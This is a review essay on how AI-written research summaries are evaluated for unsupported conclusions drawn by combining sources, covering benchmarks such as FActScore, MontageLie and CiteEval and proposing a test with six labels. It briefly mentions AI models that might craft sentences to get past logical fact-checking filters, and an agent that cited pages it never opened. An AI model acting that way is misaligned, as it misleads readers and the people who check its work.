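There is some evidence, though weak, that the model's scores agree with human judgment. Three experts scored 120 reports, all written by Qwen's system, and Fan and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the model's scores came close to the experts' averages. They measured the agreement on the same 120 reports, so the prompts might do worse on reports not used in the tuning.

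The judge also scores each report's quality, and its instructions reserve the top originality mark for reports in which "independent insights are prominent". A system that draws its own conclusion from two sources could therefore lose points for factuality but gain them for originality.

### Sentences that follow from earlier sentences

ALCE gives every uncited statement a recall of 0. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unfair because some sentences have nothing to cite, such as those that only repeat the user's question or work out a consequence of what the answer has already stated.

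Annotators therefore sorted each statement by origin before judging its citations. A statement could come from the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Annotators rated the citations from 1 to 5 only if the statement came at least partly from the passages. They marked all other statements "not applicable", which excluded those statements from the score.

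About 9.3% of statements came only from earlier sentences of the answer. One example from Xu and colleagues is the calculation that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, which Wikipedia might allow as a routine calculation. Another begins with "Therefore" and concludes that some planets can't orbit the Sun in the opposite direction. Depending on what the answer said earlier, that could be the "A and B, therefore C" reasoning that Wikipedia's rule describes.

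Suppose an AI model reports the mill's closure with a citation, then the unemployment figures with a citation, and finishes with "Therefore, the closure raised unemployment." The last sentence would go unscored if an annotator decided that it came from the two before it, or saw that it doesn't follow from them and attributed it to the model's own knowledge. An annotator would rate its citations, presumably as poor, only if they thought the passages partly supported it. ALCE would give the sentence a recall of 0, but only because it has no citation.

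Xu and colleagues' exemption makes sense for measuring citations, which was their goal. Their sorting could also help a reviewer find improper synthesis, by using the category as a list of sentences to read, since annotators agreed almost perfectly on where statements came from (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the category also includes plain arithmetic and replies that no answer could be found, so the 9.3% isn't a rate of improper synthesis.

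The automatic version also agreed with human ratings better than older measures did, with a correlation of 0.731 for single statements, compared with 0.409 for ALCE-style recall. Part of that gain came from using a stronger judge. When GPT-4o did a similar joint check, the correlation was already 0.607. The automatic version also followed the same rating guidelines as the human raters, which the older measures did not.

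### Joint evidence without missing premises

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) compares 360 reports from nine deep research systems. It has the best rule for checking claims of any evaluation discussed here. The judging model may combine evidence from several sources to accept a claim, but it must "not infer missing premises". If a source supports only part of a claim, the judging model must record partial support.

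Applying the rule is much like listing every premise of a deduction and looking for each one in the sources. "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" depends on the premise that the closure caused the rise. Neither source contains that premise, so the sentence should get partial support at most. The sentence about the station and the church passes because it depends on no further premise. The rule improves on both the separate check and a lenient joint check.

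The before-and-after sentence would probably pass too. The instruction stops a judge from filling gaps in an argument, but the only missing premise here is that "year" means calendar year, and few judges would object to that. A strict editor would object to the hint about the mill, which the instruction doesn't cover.

The judge applies this rule to few sentences in a report because it requests a check only if the result could change a score. Wu and colleagues warn that these checks do not replace a full factual audit. In one case, the judge found that a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described the spinning cone column but cited a study of a different technology. The report's score on one evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3.

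Such catches did not change how often the evaluation agreed with a human reviewer overall. Wu and colleagues compared the evaluation's preferences with the reviewer's on 80 pairs of reports. The two agreed on 69 pairs, whether or not the scoring model received the results of the checks. Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 58.75%. With only one reviewer, it is hard to tell how much of that disagreement came from errors by the model.

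Like Fan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reward unpublished conclusions, which Wikipedia forbids. Their scores for reasoning and for integrating findings should favour a report that argues well for such a conclusion over one that only lists facts. They also assess whether inferences are valid, so a report could lose points for a careless causal claim but would not lose them for a valid one that nobody has published.

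### The Wiki Live Challenge

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on Wikipedia's own standards, so it might seem more likely to test for original research. It compares articles that deep research systems wrote in December 2025 with 100 Wikipedia articles on the same topics. The Wikipedia articles were created between March and December 2025 and had already become Good Articles, a quality grade that an article gets after another editor reviews it.

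Editors award the grade by six criteria, the second of which is "Verifiable with no original research". Wang and colleagues base their evaluation on the first four. But they score the second with two measures that don't test for original research: the share of the Wikipedia article's facts that the AI-written article covers, and reference accuracy, which is the share of the AI-written article's statements that the cited pages support.

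Their 39 criteria for writing quality come slightly closer. One lists editorialising words, including "only", so it would count against "only 160 wars" in the sentence about the United Nations. The list doesn't include "but", so the criterion would miss the version that uses that word to imply the opposite. The judging model also compares whole articles and picks a winner on each criterion, without checking individual sentences against their sources.

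Reference accuracy ranged from 7.34% to 67.60%. The cited pages contradicted between 2.94% and 6.87% of statements. The last column in the table is 100% minus both figures, which assumes that they have the same denominator.

| System | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 67.60% | 3.14% | 29.26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.98% | 4.23% | 28.79% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 61.44% | 6.87% | 31.69% |
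| Perplexity | 28.27% | 3.04% | 68.69% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.34% | 2.94% | 89.72% |

Even for the best systems, more than a quarter of the statements were neither supported nor contradicted. Most improper synthesis would be in this group, along with several other kinds of statements.

Some of the statements may be well sourced, because Wang and colleagues fetched the cited pages automatically and a paywall can leave the judge with nothing to read. They warn that reference accuracy is a supplementary figure, not a definitive measure. They also report no reference accuracy for the Good Articles, which often cite books and newspapers that a program can't open. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 67.60% is far below what experienced editors achieve.

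Other statements may have been paired with the wrong source. If a statement has no citation directly after it, the extracting model has to use the next citation in the text. Suppose an article cites Source 1 for the mill's closure, adds without a footnote that the closure drove unemployment to 9%, and then cites a newspaper for the reopening of the library. The judge would check the unemployment claim against the newspaper story about the library. This may be why LangChain with GPT-4.1, which cited very little, scored so low. An uncited conclusion at the end of an article has no later citation, so it might not be checked at all.

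The judge's instructions probably add some acceptable combinations to the group. They count a statement as consistent if at least one sentence in the source material "directly entails or clearly confirms" it. Read strictly, this test is even narrower than checking each whole document separately. If Source 2 gave Harwick's unemployment for 2018 in one sentence and for 2020 in the next, neither sentence alone would confirm a rise of four points, so a routine calculation would count as unsupported. The judging model may well apply the test less strictly in practice.

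The rest would be real faults: details that the cited page doesn't contain, findings stated too broadly, and conclusions drawn from several sources. Wang and colleagues don't divide this group any further, so improper synthesis could account for most of these faults or hardly any.

The low rate of contradiction doesn't help narrow this down. A source can contradict a claim only if it covers the same question, and the sources behind an improper synthesis usually don't. Neither Harwick source contradicts the claim that the closure drove unemployment to 9%, because neither covers what caused the rise. A system could write an article made up entirely of such claims and still have a contradiction rate of zero.

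## Catching meaning that lies only in the combination

Most of the evaluations above judge one statement at a time. Some researchers split each statement into smaller pieces first, which helps them find a wrong date in an otherwise accurate sentence. But splitting also makes improper synthesis harder to find, because it can remove the meaning the writer added by joining the parts.

### Splitting a text into atomic facts

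*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known measure of this kind. A model splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and checks each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is a simple proportion:

FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

A language model's score is its average over many texts, leaving out any prompts that it declined to answer.

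Min and colleagues split sentences into separate facts because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average in 2023, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Marking such a sentence right or wrong hides the difference between one bad date and an invented life story, while a label such as "partly supported" leaves annotators to argue over what "partly" means. When people checked biographies against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the same formula.

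The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source's contents don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because these assumptions hold fairly well for dates, jobs and places of birth. They hold much less well for claims about causes or importance.

The annotators marked some facts as irrelevant because those facts depended on an earlier, unsupported fact, and this lowered the score. But they had no label for an unsupported connection between two supported facts.

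### Two opposite sentences with the same score

Wikipedia's two sentences about the United Nations show what the formula misses. One uses "but" to imply that the UN has failed to keep the peace, and the other uses "only" to imply that it has succeeded. Both split into the same atomic facts:

- The United Nations' stated objective is to maintain international peace and security.
- There have been 160 wars throughout the world since the creation of the United Nations.

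If a good source supports each fact, both sentences score two out of two, or 100%.

A careful splitter might keep the word "only". The checker would then have to decide whether a tally of wars supports "only 160", a debatable question of the kind the formula assumes won't arise. If the checker rejected the word, the flattering sentence would score 50% and the damning one would still score 100%, although neither conclusion is better supported.

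A better checking model wouldn't fix this, because the checker judges each fact separately and the formula only counts the verdicts. Any two texts that split into the same facts get the same score, even if they connect those facts differently. A connection can affect the score only if the splitter lists it as a separate fact. A splitter might divide "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" into the closure, the 9% and the claim that one caused the other. Neither Harwick source supports the causal claim, so the sentence would score 67%. If the splitter left that claim out, the sentence would score 100%. An implied conclusion is even harder to catch, because the text has no words for the splitter to copy.

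Chiang and Lee (2024) give an obvious example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee didn't measure errors of this kind and wrote that earlier researchers hadn't either.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) offers a little evidence on how often models add errors when they join true claims. The researchers split biographies into claims and had a small Llama model merge the claims back into prose. If both steps had been perfect, the results would have been 100% factual, but they were 94.4% factual for one set and 92.7% for another. The researchers read 20 of the faulty texts and blamed the merging for five. They concluded that merging seldom adds errors, but they read only texts that a factuality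 check had already faulted, and that check might have missed a text whose only fault was a false "because".

### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee measured another way that true facts can mislead when combined. A Llama model wrote in a biography of Dick Hanley that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. It had combined the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the biography scores 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that there was a Dick Hanley who died in his thirties.

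Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave each model five retrieved passages and asked for a biography with citations. Their measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then checks the whole group against the one Wikipedia page that fits it best, so it can't use the swimmer's page to support the birth and the other Hanley's page to support the death. The table shows scores from human annotators, who read 100 paragraphs by each model.

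| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beats Tulu on the first measure and loses on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. They also note that ALCE's citation recall has the same weakness, because every sentence about the composite Hanley can have a correct citation.

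D-FActScore is useful here because it is based on what a reader would believe after reading the whole paragraph. But it only checks whether the reader would connect the facts to the right entity. The two sentences clearly mean the same United Nations, so this check would not catch a false conclusion that comes from combining them.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, tried to repair the individual facts instead. They argue that a fact can be "too atomic", and had GPT-4 Turbo add just enough detail to identify the person. "Ann Jansson" becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", so that a page about someone else of that name no longer supports the claim. Adding her date of birth as well would be a mistake, because many good sources about her won't mention it and the checker would then reject a true claim. They also tested two simpler ways of adding context, which changed 13.4%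 and 3.9% of claims from supported to unsupported, but human review found that excess detail caused only some of these changes.

This repair doesn't help with the United Nations example. "Since the creation of the United Nations, whose objective is to maintain peace, there have been 160 wars" is true and makes sense on its own, but it still implies, about as strongly as the original, that the UN has failed.

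A more elaborate method has the same gap. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, dropped the assumption that sources never conflict and built a probability model that links each atomic fact to every retrieved passage, and the passages to one another. In their example, one passage supports a fact, a second contradicts it, and the fact has a 32% chance of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the chance to 59%. This is a sensible way to weigh disputed evidence, but the model has no links between atomic facts, so it can't represent a connection the writer made between them.

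### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a test of misleading combinations with 1,303 cases. Each case has a long source (a television transcript or a literary text), an accurate summary and four misleading versions of that summary. The name comes from film editing, where rearranging real scenes can tell a new story.

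To make a misleading version, GPT-4o mini lists the summary's events in order and a program shuffles them. GPT-4o mini then rewrites the story one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike was violent, he and Amy broke up, and she later went out with John. The false version says she went out with John before Mike was violent, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

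The difficulty depends on what share of event pairs are in the wrong order. The easy versions have 80% to 90% of pairs reversed, the medium ones 55% to 65%, the hard ones 30% to 40%, and the extreme ones only 5% to 15%. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them and makes an extreme case. Two annotators checked 200 of the false versions and found that, at every level, at least 98% kept the events intact and at least 96% changed the meaning.

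Zheng and colleagues scored each method by its AUC-ROC. This is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen accurate summary a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method gets 100, and one that scores summaries at random, or gives them all the same score, gets 50.

| Method | What it checks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
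| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

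FActScore did no better than guessing, as the formula predicts. Zheng and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, which scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once, so working on atomic facts lowered the score by almost 14 points. Even 64.23 is poor, and it may overstate the model's understanding. ROUGE-1, which only counts the words a summary shares with its source, averaged 53.96, so a method can score a few points above chance without taking order into account.

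These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The newer models may well score above 64.23 when they read both texts whole. A stronger model would help FActScore much less, unless it also wrote out the order of events as separate facts.

MontageLie is also easier than finding improper synthesis in one respect. Its false versions aren't made entirely of true statements, because they get the order of events wrong. If a text puts the violence after the outing, a careful judge can find the contradiction by checking the order in the source. The two Harwick sources, however, don't contradict the claim that the mill's closure raised unemployment.

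### DoveScore and its limits

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DoveScore. It separates events ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") from descriptions that have no place in time ("Octopuses have three hearts"), and checks each against the source. It then puts the supported events in two orders, one from the source and one from the summary, and compares them:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

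Here α is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

DoveScore beat the other text-splitting methods by more than eight points, but it beat GPT-4o mini's reading of the whole text by only one. On the extreme cases it did worse than both GPT-4o mini and Qwen-3-32B. One possible reason is that its formula deducts little when two events are swapped. If a summary has five events and five descriptions, all true, but two neighbouring events have changed places, its order score is 0.9 and its DoveScore is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95. The summary loses only five points out of a hundred, even if those two events are the violence and the outing and swapping them blames the wrong person.

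DoveScore's larger limit is that it can catch a false cause only when the writer has also changed the order of events. "The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year" gets full marks because the events are in the right order, even though it hints that the closure caused the unemployment. The United Nations sentence has no sequence to get wrong, since a standing objective and a running total don't come before or after each other. The order score could be a useful warning in a history or a news report, but most of the improper syntheses in Wikipedia's disputes would pass it.

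### Discourse link errors

Before FActScore, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted the errors in 2,250 machine-written news summaries into seven types. One type, the discourse link error, is a mistake in how statements connect, such as a wrong order or a false cause. In their example, the source describes scientists sequencing the DNA of Ebola, then identifying possible vaccines, and finally running successful trials. The summary puts the trials before the sequencing.

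A false "because" between two true facts fits this category well. An annotator using the FRANK types could record the Mount Fuji sentence as a link error, whereas FActScore might count two true facts. But another type covers any information that isn't in the source, and "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" could reasonably be assigned to that type instead. When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

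Pagnoni and colleagues report no discourse errors in the 1,000 one-sentence summaries, explaining that such errors occur in the links between sentences. That explanation is too narrow for improper synthesis, because each United Nations example is a single sentence with the faulty connection in the middle.

Link errors were rare in the summaries of that time. *FRSUM* (2022) put them under "other", along with unclear pronouns and bad grammar, because all three seldom occurred. That is weak evidence about current systems, since the models back then usually summarised one article, often by copying parts of it, and had few chances to connect things that the article hadn't connected. Pagnoni and colleagues also found that the better models of 2021 made fewer mistakes overall, but that discourse errors made up a larger share of the rest. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving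 Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three automatic measures on the FRANK summaries, and they generally did worst on discourse errors, a group that also includes wrong pronouns.

### Sound claims that mislead

Some fact-checking systems test for logical soundness. They translate a claim into a formula and accept it only if it follows from premises they have already verified. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (April 2026), Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao argued that this test can't detect misleading claims, because readers draw conclusions that don't follow in formal logic.

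In the main example, the one verified premise is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and the system has to check the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries. The claim passes because "A" logically entails "A or B" for any B. But most readers will conclude that other countries might face an increase, which the premise doesn't support.

Another of their examples is closer to improper synthesis. From the same premise, classical logic also allows "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", because a true statement remains true under any condition. Readers usually take "if" to mean "only if", so they will conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the increase. The inference is logically valid, but it suggests a connection between interest rates and tariffs that isn't in the premise.

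These examples are rather artificial. No honest writer who knew that the tariffs were for France would write "France or some other countries". Chan and colleagues answer that AI models could learn to produce such sentences to get past a logical filter, which is possible but speculative. Ordinary uses of "and" support their case better. People who read that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. The Harwick sentence about the mill and the following year's unemployment works the same way.

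Defenders of formal checking can reply that they promised to check only the literal claim, and that the literal claim is often what matters. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 121 works, makes roughly this point about arithmetic. It describes a system that uses a logical solver to check financial claims against companies' filings. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Such a tool would be useful to a reviewer checking a routine calculation.

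Defenders could also write down the implied claim and check it. Chan and colleagues propose a similar method called "claim expansion". A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, a logical checker tests each one against the premises, and the claim's score is the share that pass. For the United Nations sentence with "but", the model should list "The United Nations has failed to keep the peace", and for the version with "only", it should list the opposite. Neither conclusion follows from the sources. This is the only method in this section that could identify the unsupported conclusion in each version, and it automates the step that reviewers find hardest, putting an implication into words.

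Chan and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and their scoring rule brings back the problem with averages. If the model lists four harmless conclusions and the one about the UN's failure, the sentence scores 80%. Listing more harmless conclusions would raise the score without changing the sentence. Showing a reviewer each conclusion that fails would be better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also list conclusions no real reader would draw.

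They also reject the simpler idea of requiring a claim to be sound and to pass some further test, because people accept many reasonable conclusions that aren't sound. If a source reports that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates, most people will agree that it might not raise them, but this doesn't follow logically. The objection is fair for a general fact-checker. It matters less for someone checking a summary, because a writer who has to remove such a sentence can go back to what the source said.

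Kekatos and colleagues accept the main argument as a real limit on formal methods. They warn that a method of splitting or translating claims may preserve a claim's truth but not what it implies. Splitting the United Nations sentences is a clear example. In the works they surveyed, they also found no accepted test for whether splitting a claim preserves even its truth.

The survey describes a related gap in methods that test whether small changes can fool a fact-checking system. These methods alter the words of a text or the pixels of an image, but people often mislead by using unaltered material in the wrong context, such as a real statistic attached to the wrong population or a genuine photograph of another event. The editor who applied the Harvard manual to Jones did something similar with accurate descriptions of the manual. Kekatos and colleagues think a checker would need to examine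 how the claim, the evidence and the context relate, and they list this among the open problems.

### Do models infer what people infer?

Claim expansion works only if models notice the conclusions that people draw. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They gave Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini 30 short passages about everyday events and social situations. The models listed what each passage stated or implied, discarded inferences that seemed unfounded, and judged the order of events. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 280 people, a mix of university students and paid online workers.

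The models' judgments of whether a statement was explicit, deducible or wrong matched the human majority's in 56% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of passages. Agreement was lowest on timing, at 33% to 60%. People usually inferred an order from their knowledge of how such events unfold, while the models often gave the answer that there was no clear relation. On the social passages, the models gave that answer a third of the time and the human majority about 7%.

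That is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch "The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year", since readers infer a cause from the order of events. People also added many inferences that the models had missed. But people often disagreed with each other. On timing, an average of 69% sided with the majority for the social passages and 77% for the others, so a model can't be expected to match people's answers every time.

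The models were also stricter than people about the social passages. Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements as wrong, while the human majority rejected 7%. Strictness helps a model judge whether a source supports a conclusion, but makes it worse at predicting what readers will conclude. A reviewer who uses the same model for both jobs should probably give it separate instructions for each, and shouldn't treat a short list of implications as proof that a sentence has no others. The study covered only 30 passages and two models from 2024, so it can't show how well current models do either job.

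### Selecting facts that mislead

A summary can also imply something false by leaving out facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this in groups of AI agents discussing a question. They split the background to each of 1,754 ethical and news questions into atomic facts, distributed the facts among the agents, and tracked which ones the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds. GPT-5 then judged whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue.

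After three rounds, the facts that at least one agent still mentioned gave a misleading picture in 64.5% of the ethical cases and 58.4% of the news cases. For the facts that every agent still mentioned, the figures were 97.2% and 89.8%. Wan and colleagues call these shared facts "individually factual but collectively misleading". The agents tended to keep general statements and drop details, including the conditions needed to interpret what was left.

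The very high figures for facts shared by all the agents are less surprising than they look, because few facts remained in every agent's answer, and almost any issue will look distorted when described with only two or three facts. GPT-5 also helped select the facts that counted as important before it judged the results. Agents in a discussion have a different task from a model writing a summary, but deep research systems do pass notes from one agent to another, and each agent can drop a qualification that the next one needed.

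Wan and colleagues also gave a group ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full background. The group misjudged 19.2% of them. FActScore measures only whether the facts in a text have support, so any selection of true facts would get a perfect score, however misleading. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for what the text omits. To find a misleading omission, a reviewer has to start from the sources and ask whether anything missing from the summary would change what a reader concludes.

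## Building a direct test for improper synthesis

A direct test has to establish what readers will conclude from a summary, then check whether any source draws the same conclusion. None of the measures above does both. Most of the parts for such a test exist, but researchers built them for other purposes, and several would need changes.

### Choosing the sources that count

In a closed test, only the documents given to the model count as sources. In an open test, as under Wikipedia's rule, any reliable source anywhere counts.

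The closed test is more conclusive because anyone with the same documents can check whether a passage is in them. The open test can find a source, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A tester should run the closed test on every conclusion, run the open test only on those that fail, and report both results.

Wu and colleagues already ask their judging model whether a claim's own citations support it and whether all the evidence collected does. The second question would need to change, because it concerns whether the claim is true. A checker could gather benefit records and interviews showing that the closure did raise unemployment, but that would be original research, and the argument would still be unpublished.

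It isn't obvious which documents a deep research system was "given". Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A system can also use a page without citing it, as AI-Q did with PwC's percentage. The safest choice is to save the full text of every page the system opened or cited, on the day it wrote the report. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, recommend a similar frozen copy for testing legal AI, since the law may change between the answer and the check. In an open test, the tester should also record the date of the search, because a newspaper might publish the missing argument a week after it.

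### Writing down what readers conclude

Singha Roy and colleagues use a model to extract the claims in which a report takes a stance or presents a takeaway, keeping each claim's confidence and scope. This step should catch "The closure drove unemployment to 9%". It would probably miss "The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year", because the model extracts conclusions as the report states them. The list of claims should also include sentences that follow only from earlier sentences in the answer. CiteEval leaves these sentences out of its score.

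To test for implied conclusions, the tester needs readers who haven't seen the sources and don't know what the test is for. The tester gives five of them the whole paragraph and asks each to write, in full sentences, anything they would conclude that the paragraph doesn't state. Someone who already knows that neither source connects the mill with unemployment reads differently from an ordinary reader, and someone looking for improper synthesis will find it too often.

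If four of the five readers write some version of "the closure raised unemployment", that conclusion goes on the list, but a conclusion only one reader writes, such as that the mill's owners behaved badly, does not. This roughly follows the courts' requirement that an implication be strong. A model could suggest further conclusions, as in claim expansion, but only after the readers have written their own, because a suggested conclusion is hard to ignore.

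### Six labels

Other annotators, who do have the sources, then give each conclusion the first label in this table that fits.

| Label | When it applies | Harwick example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A source makes the claim in nearly the same words | The mill closed in March 2019. |
| Reworded | A source makes the claim in other words or more specifically | Hundreds of jobs went when the mill closed. |
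| Routinely calculated | Simple arithmetic on comparable sourced figures gives the claim | Unemployment rose four points from 2018 to 2020. |
| Derived | The sources together entail the claim, but none makes it | Unemployment was higher the year after the closure than the year before it. |
| Implied | Most readers conclude it, but neither the text nor any source states it | The closure raised unemployment (taken from "the mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year"). |
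| Unsupported | The text states it, but the sources neither make nor entail it | The closure drove unemployment to 9%. |

One sentence can need two entries. The sentence labeled "derived" also suggests that the closure caused the rise. If enough readers noticed that suggestion, it gets its own entry, labeled "implied".

A conclusion with one of the last three labels counts as improper synthesis if it depends on joining material from different sources or from separate parts of one source. The invented claim that the mill employed 900 people doesn't count because, although unsupported, it combines nothing. Derived conclusions should have a separate total so that anyone who would allow them can subtract them.

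The closest existing instructions are in *VisProve* (2026), which concerns questions about scientific documents. GPT-5.6 Sol is prompted to label how each piece of evidence supports an answer. "Quotation" means the model can read the content directly from the evidence. "Compression" means the answer condenses explicit information "without introducing a new conclusion". "Inference" covers comparison, calculation, deduction and reasoning across several pieces of evidence.

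That is nearly the distinction the test needs, but the prompt instructs the model to trust both the answer and the evidence. There is no label for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, so the model would have to label the false causal claim an inference. A tester would have to remove the instruction to trust the answer, add an "unsupported" label, and separate routine calculation from other inferences. The model also labels each piece of evidence under this prompt, but the test needs a single label for each conclusion.

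Models have difficulty applying these categories. In *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote answers and labelled each sentence's links to source sentences as quotation, compression or inference. A link counted as correct only if the document, sentence and label all matched an expert-checked reference. The best of 14 existing models had an F1 of 44.55, and a model trained for the task reached 51.21. Most models did much worse on inference than on quotation. The scoring is harsh, and stronger models have appeared since, but the paper describes a worrying error in which a model found relevant evidence and then mislabelled how it supported the sentence. People should check at least the inference labels.

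Testers can't avoid this work by reusing older datasets of "supported" claims. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a restaurant's food is subpar according to customer reviews. One review calls the food "horrible" and another criticises the broth, and the model treats the two together as confirming the claim. A Wikipedia editor might ask how many other reviews there were. A detector trained on such examples would learn to accept this kind of generalisation.

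Hirsch and colleagues' prompt is more useful for sorting. The model first decides whether all the documents together support a statement, then rates each document's own support as full, partial or none. One request therefore provides both the joint and separate checks. The results can be used to find candidates for "derived", though an annotator still has to read them.

Annotators also need a rule for ties. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which evaluates clinical claims, tells its judging model to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit, but only in a true toss-up. That rule suits medicine and resembles Wikipedia's burden of proof. But it would hide the toss-ups, which are the most informative cases, so annotators should mark them before applying it.

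### Searching for the same argument

For each conclusion that fails the closed test, a searcher looks for a reliable source that makes the same argument about the same topic, at least as strongly as the summary does.

The search will miss some articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. A published review had already found 102. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57. When two of the tools searched with a university library login, one went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79.

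So access mattered more than the choice of tool, and even the best logged-in search missed 20 articles. Searching for an argument should be harder than searching for a fixed phrase, because an economist can blame the mill without using any of the summary's words.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 conclusions fail the closed test, 30 of them have a published source, and the search finds 60% of those sources. The search clears 18 conclusions and leaves 82, of which 12 (15%) are wrongly classed as unpublished. A tester can estimate this error by adding some conclusions whose sources are known and counting how many of those sources the searcher finds. The tester should report the result as "no source found" and list the databases, queries and logins used.

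A searcher can also accept a source too easily. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles, the tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in substance, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Wikipedia's policy warns editors not to rely on passing comments, so a person should read the passage before clearing a conclusion.

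### Measuring agreement between annotators

At least two trained annotators should label every conclusion without seeing each other's answers. Their training should use examples that aren't in the test, including some that experienced editors disagree about.

Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is, because most sentences are fine and two people who nearly always answer "fine" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

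κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two annotators decide whether each of 100 sentences contains improper synthesis:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: no | 5 | 75 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 sentences. The first answers "yes" 20% of the time and the second 15%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. The annotators agree on only 10 of the 25 sentences that either one flagged, and kappa reflects this much better than the 85% agreement rate does.

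With three or more annotators, the tester can report kappa for each pair. Each label also needs its own kappa, because near-perfect agreement about arithmetic could otherwise hide a lack of agreement about implication.

Annotators are quite likely to disagree. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared summary sentences about cyber security with passages from the sources. One marked 16 refutations, another 3, and the third none. A refutation should be easier to recognise than an implied conclusion. The sample guidelines partly explain the spread. In one example, the summary is about turtle poachers in Malaysia and the passage is about Mexico, and the guidelines allow either answer to whether the passage refutes the summary.

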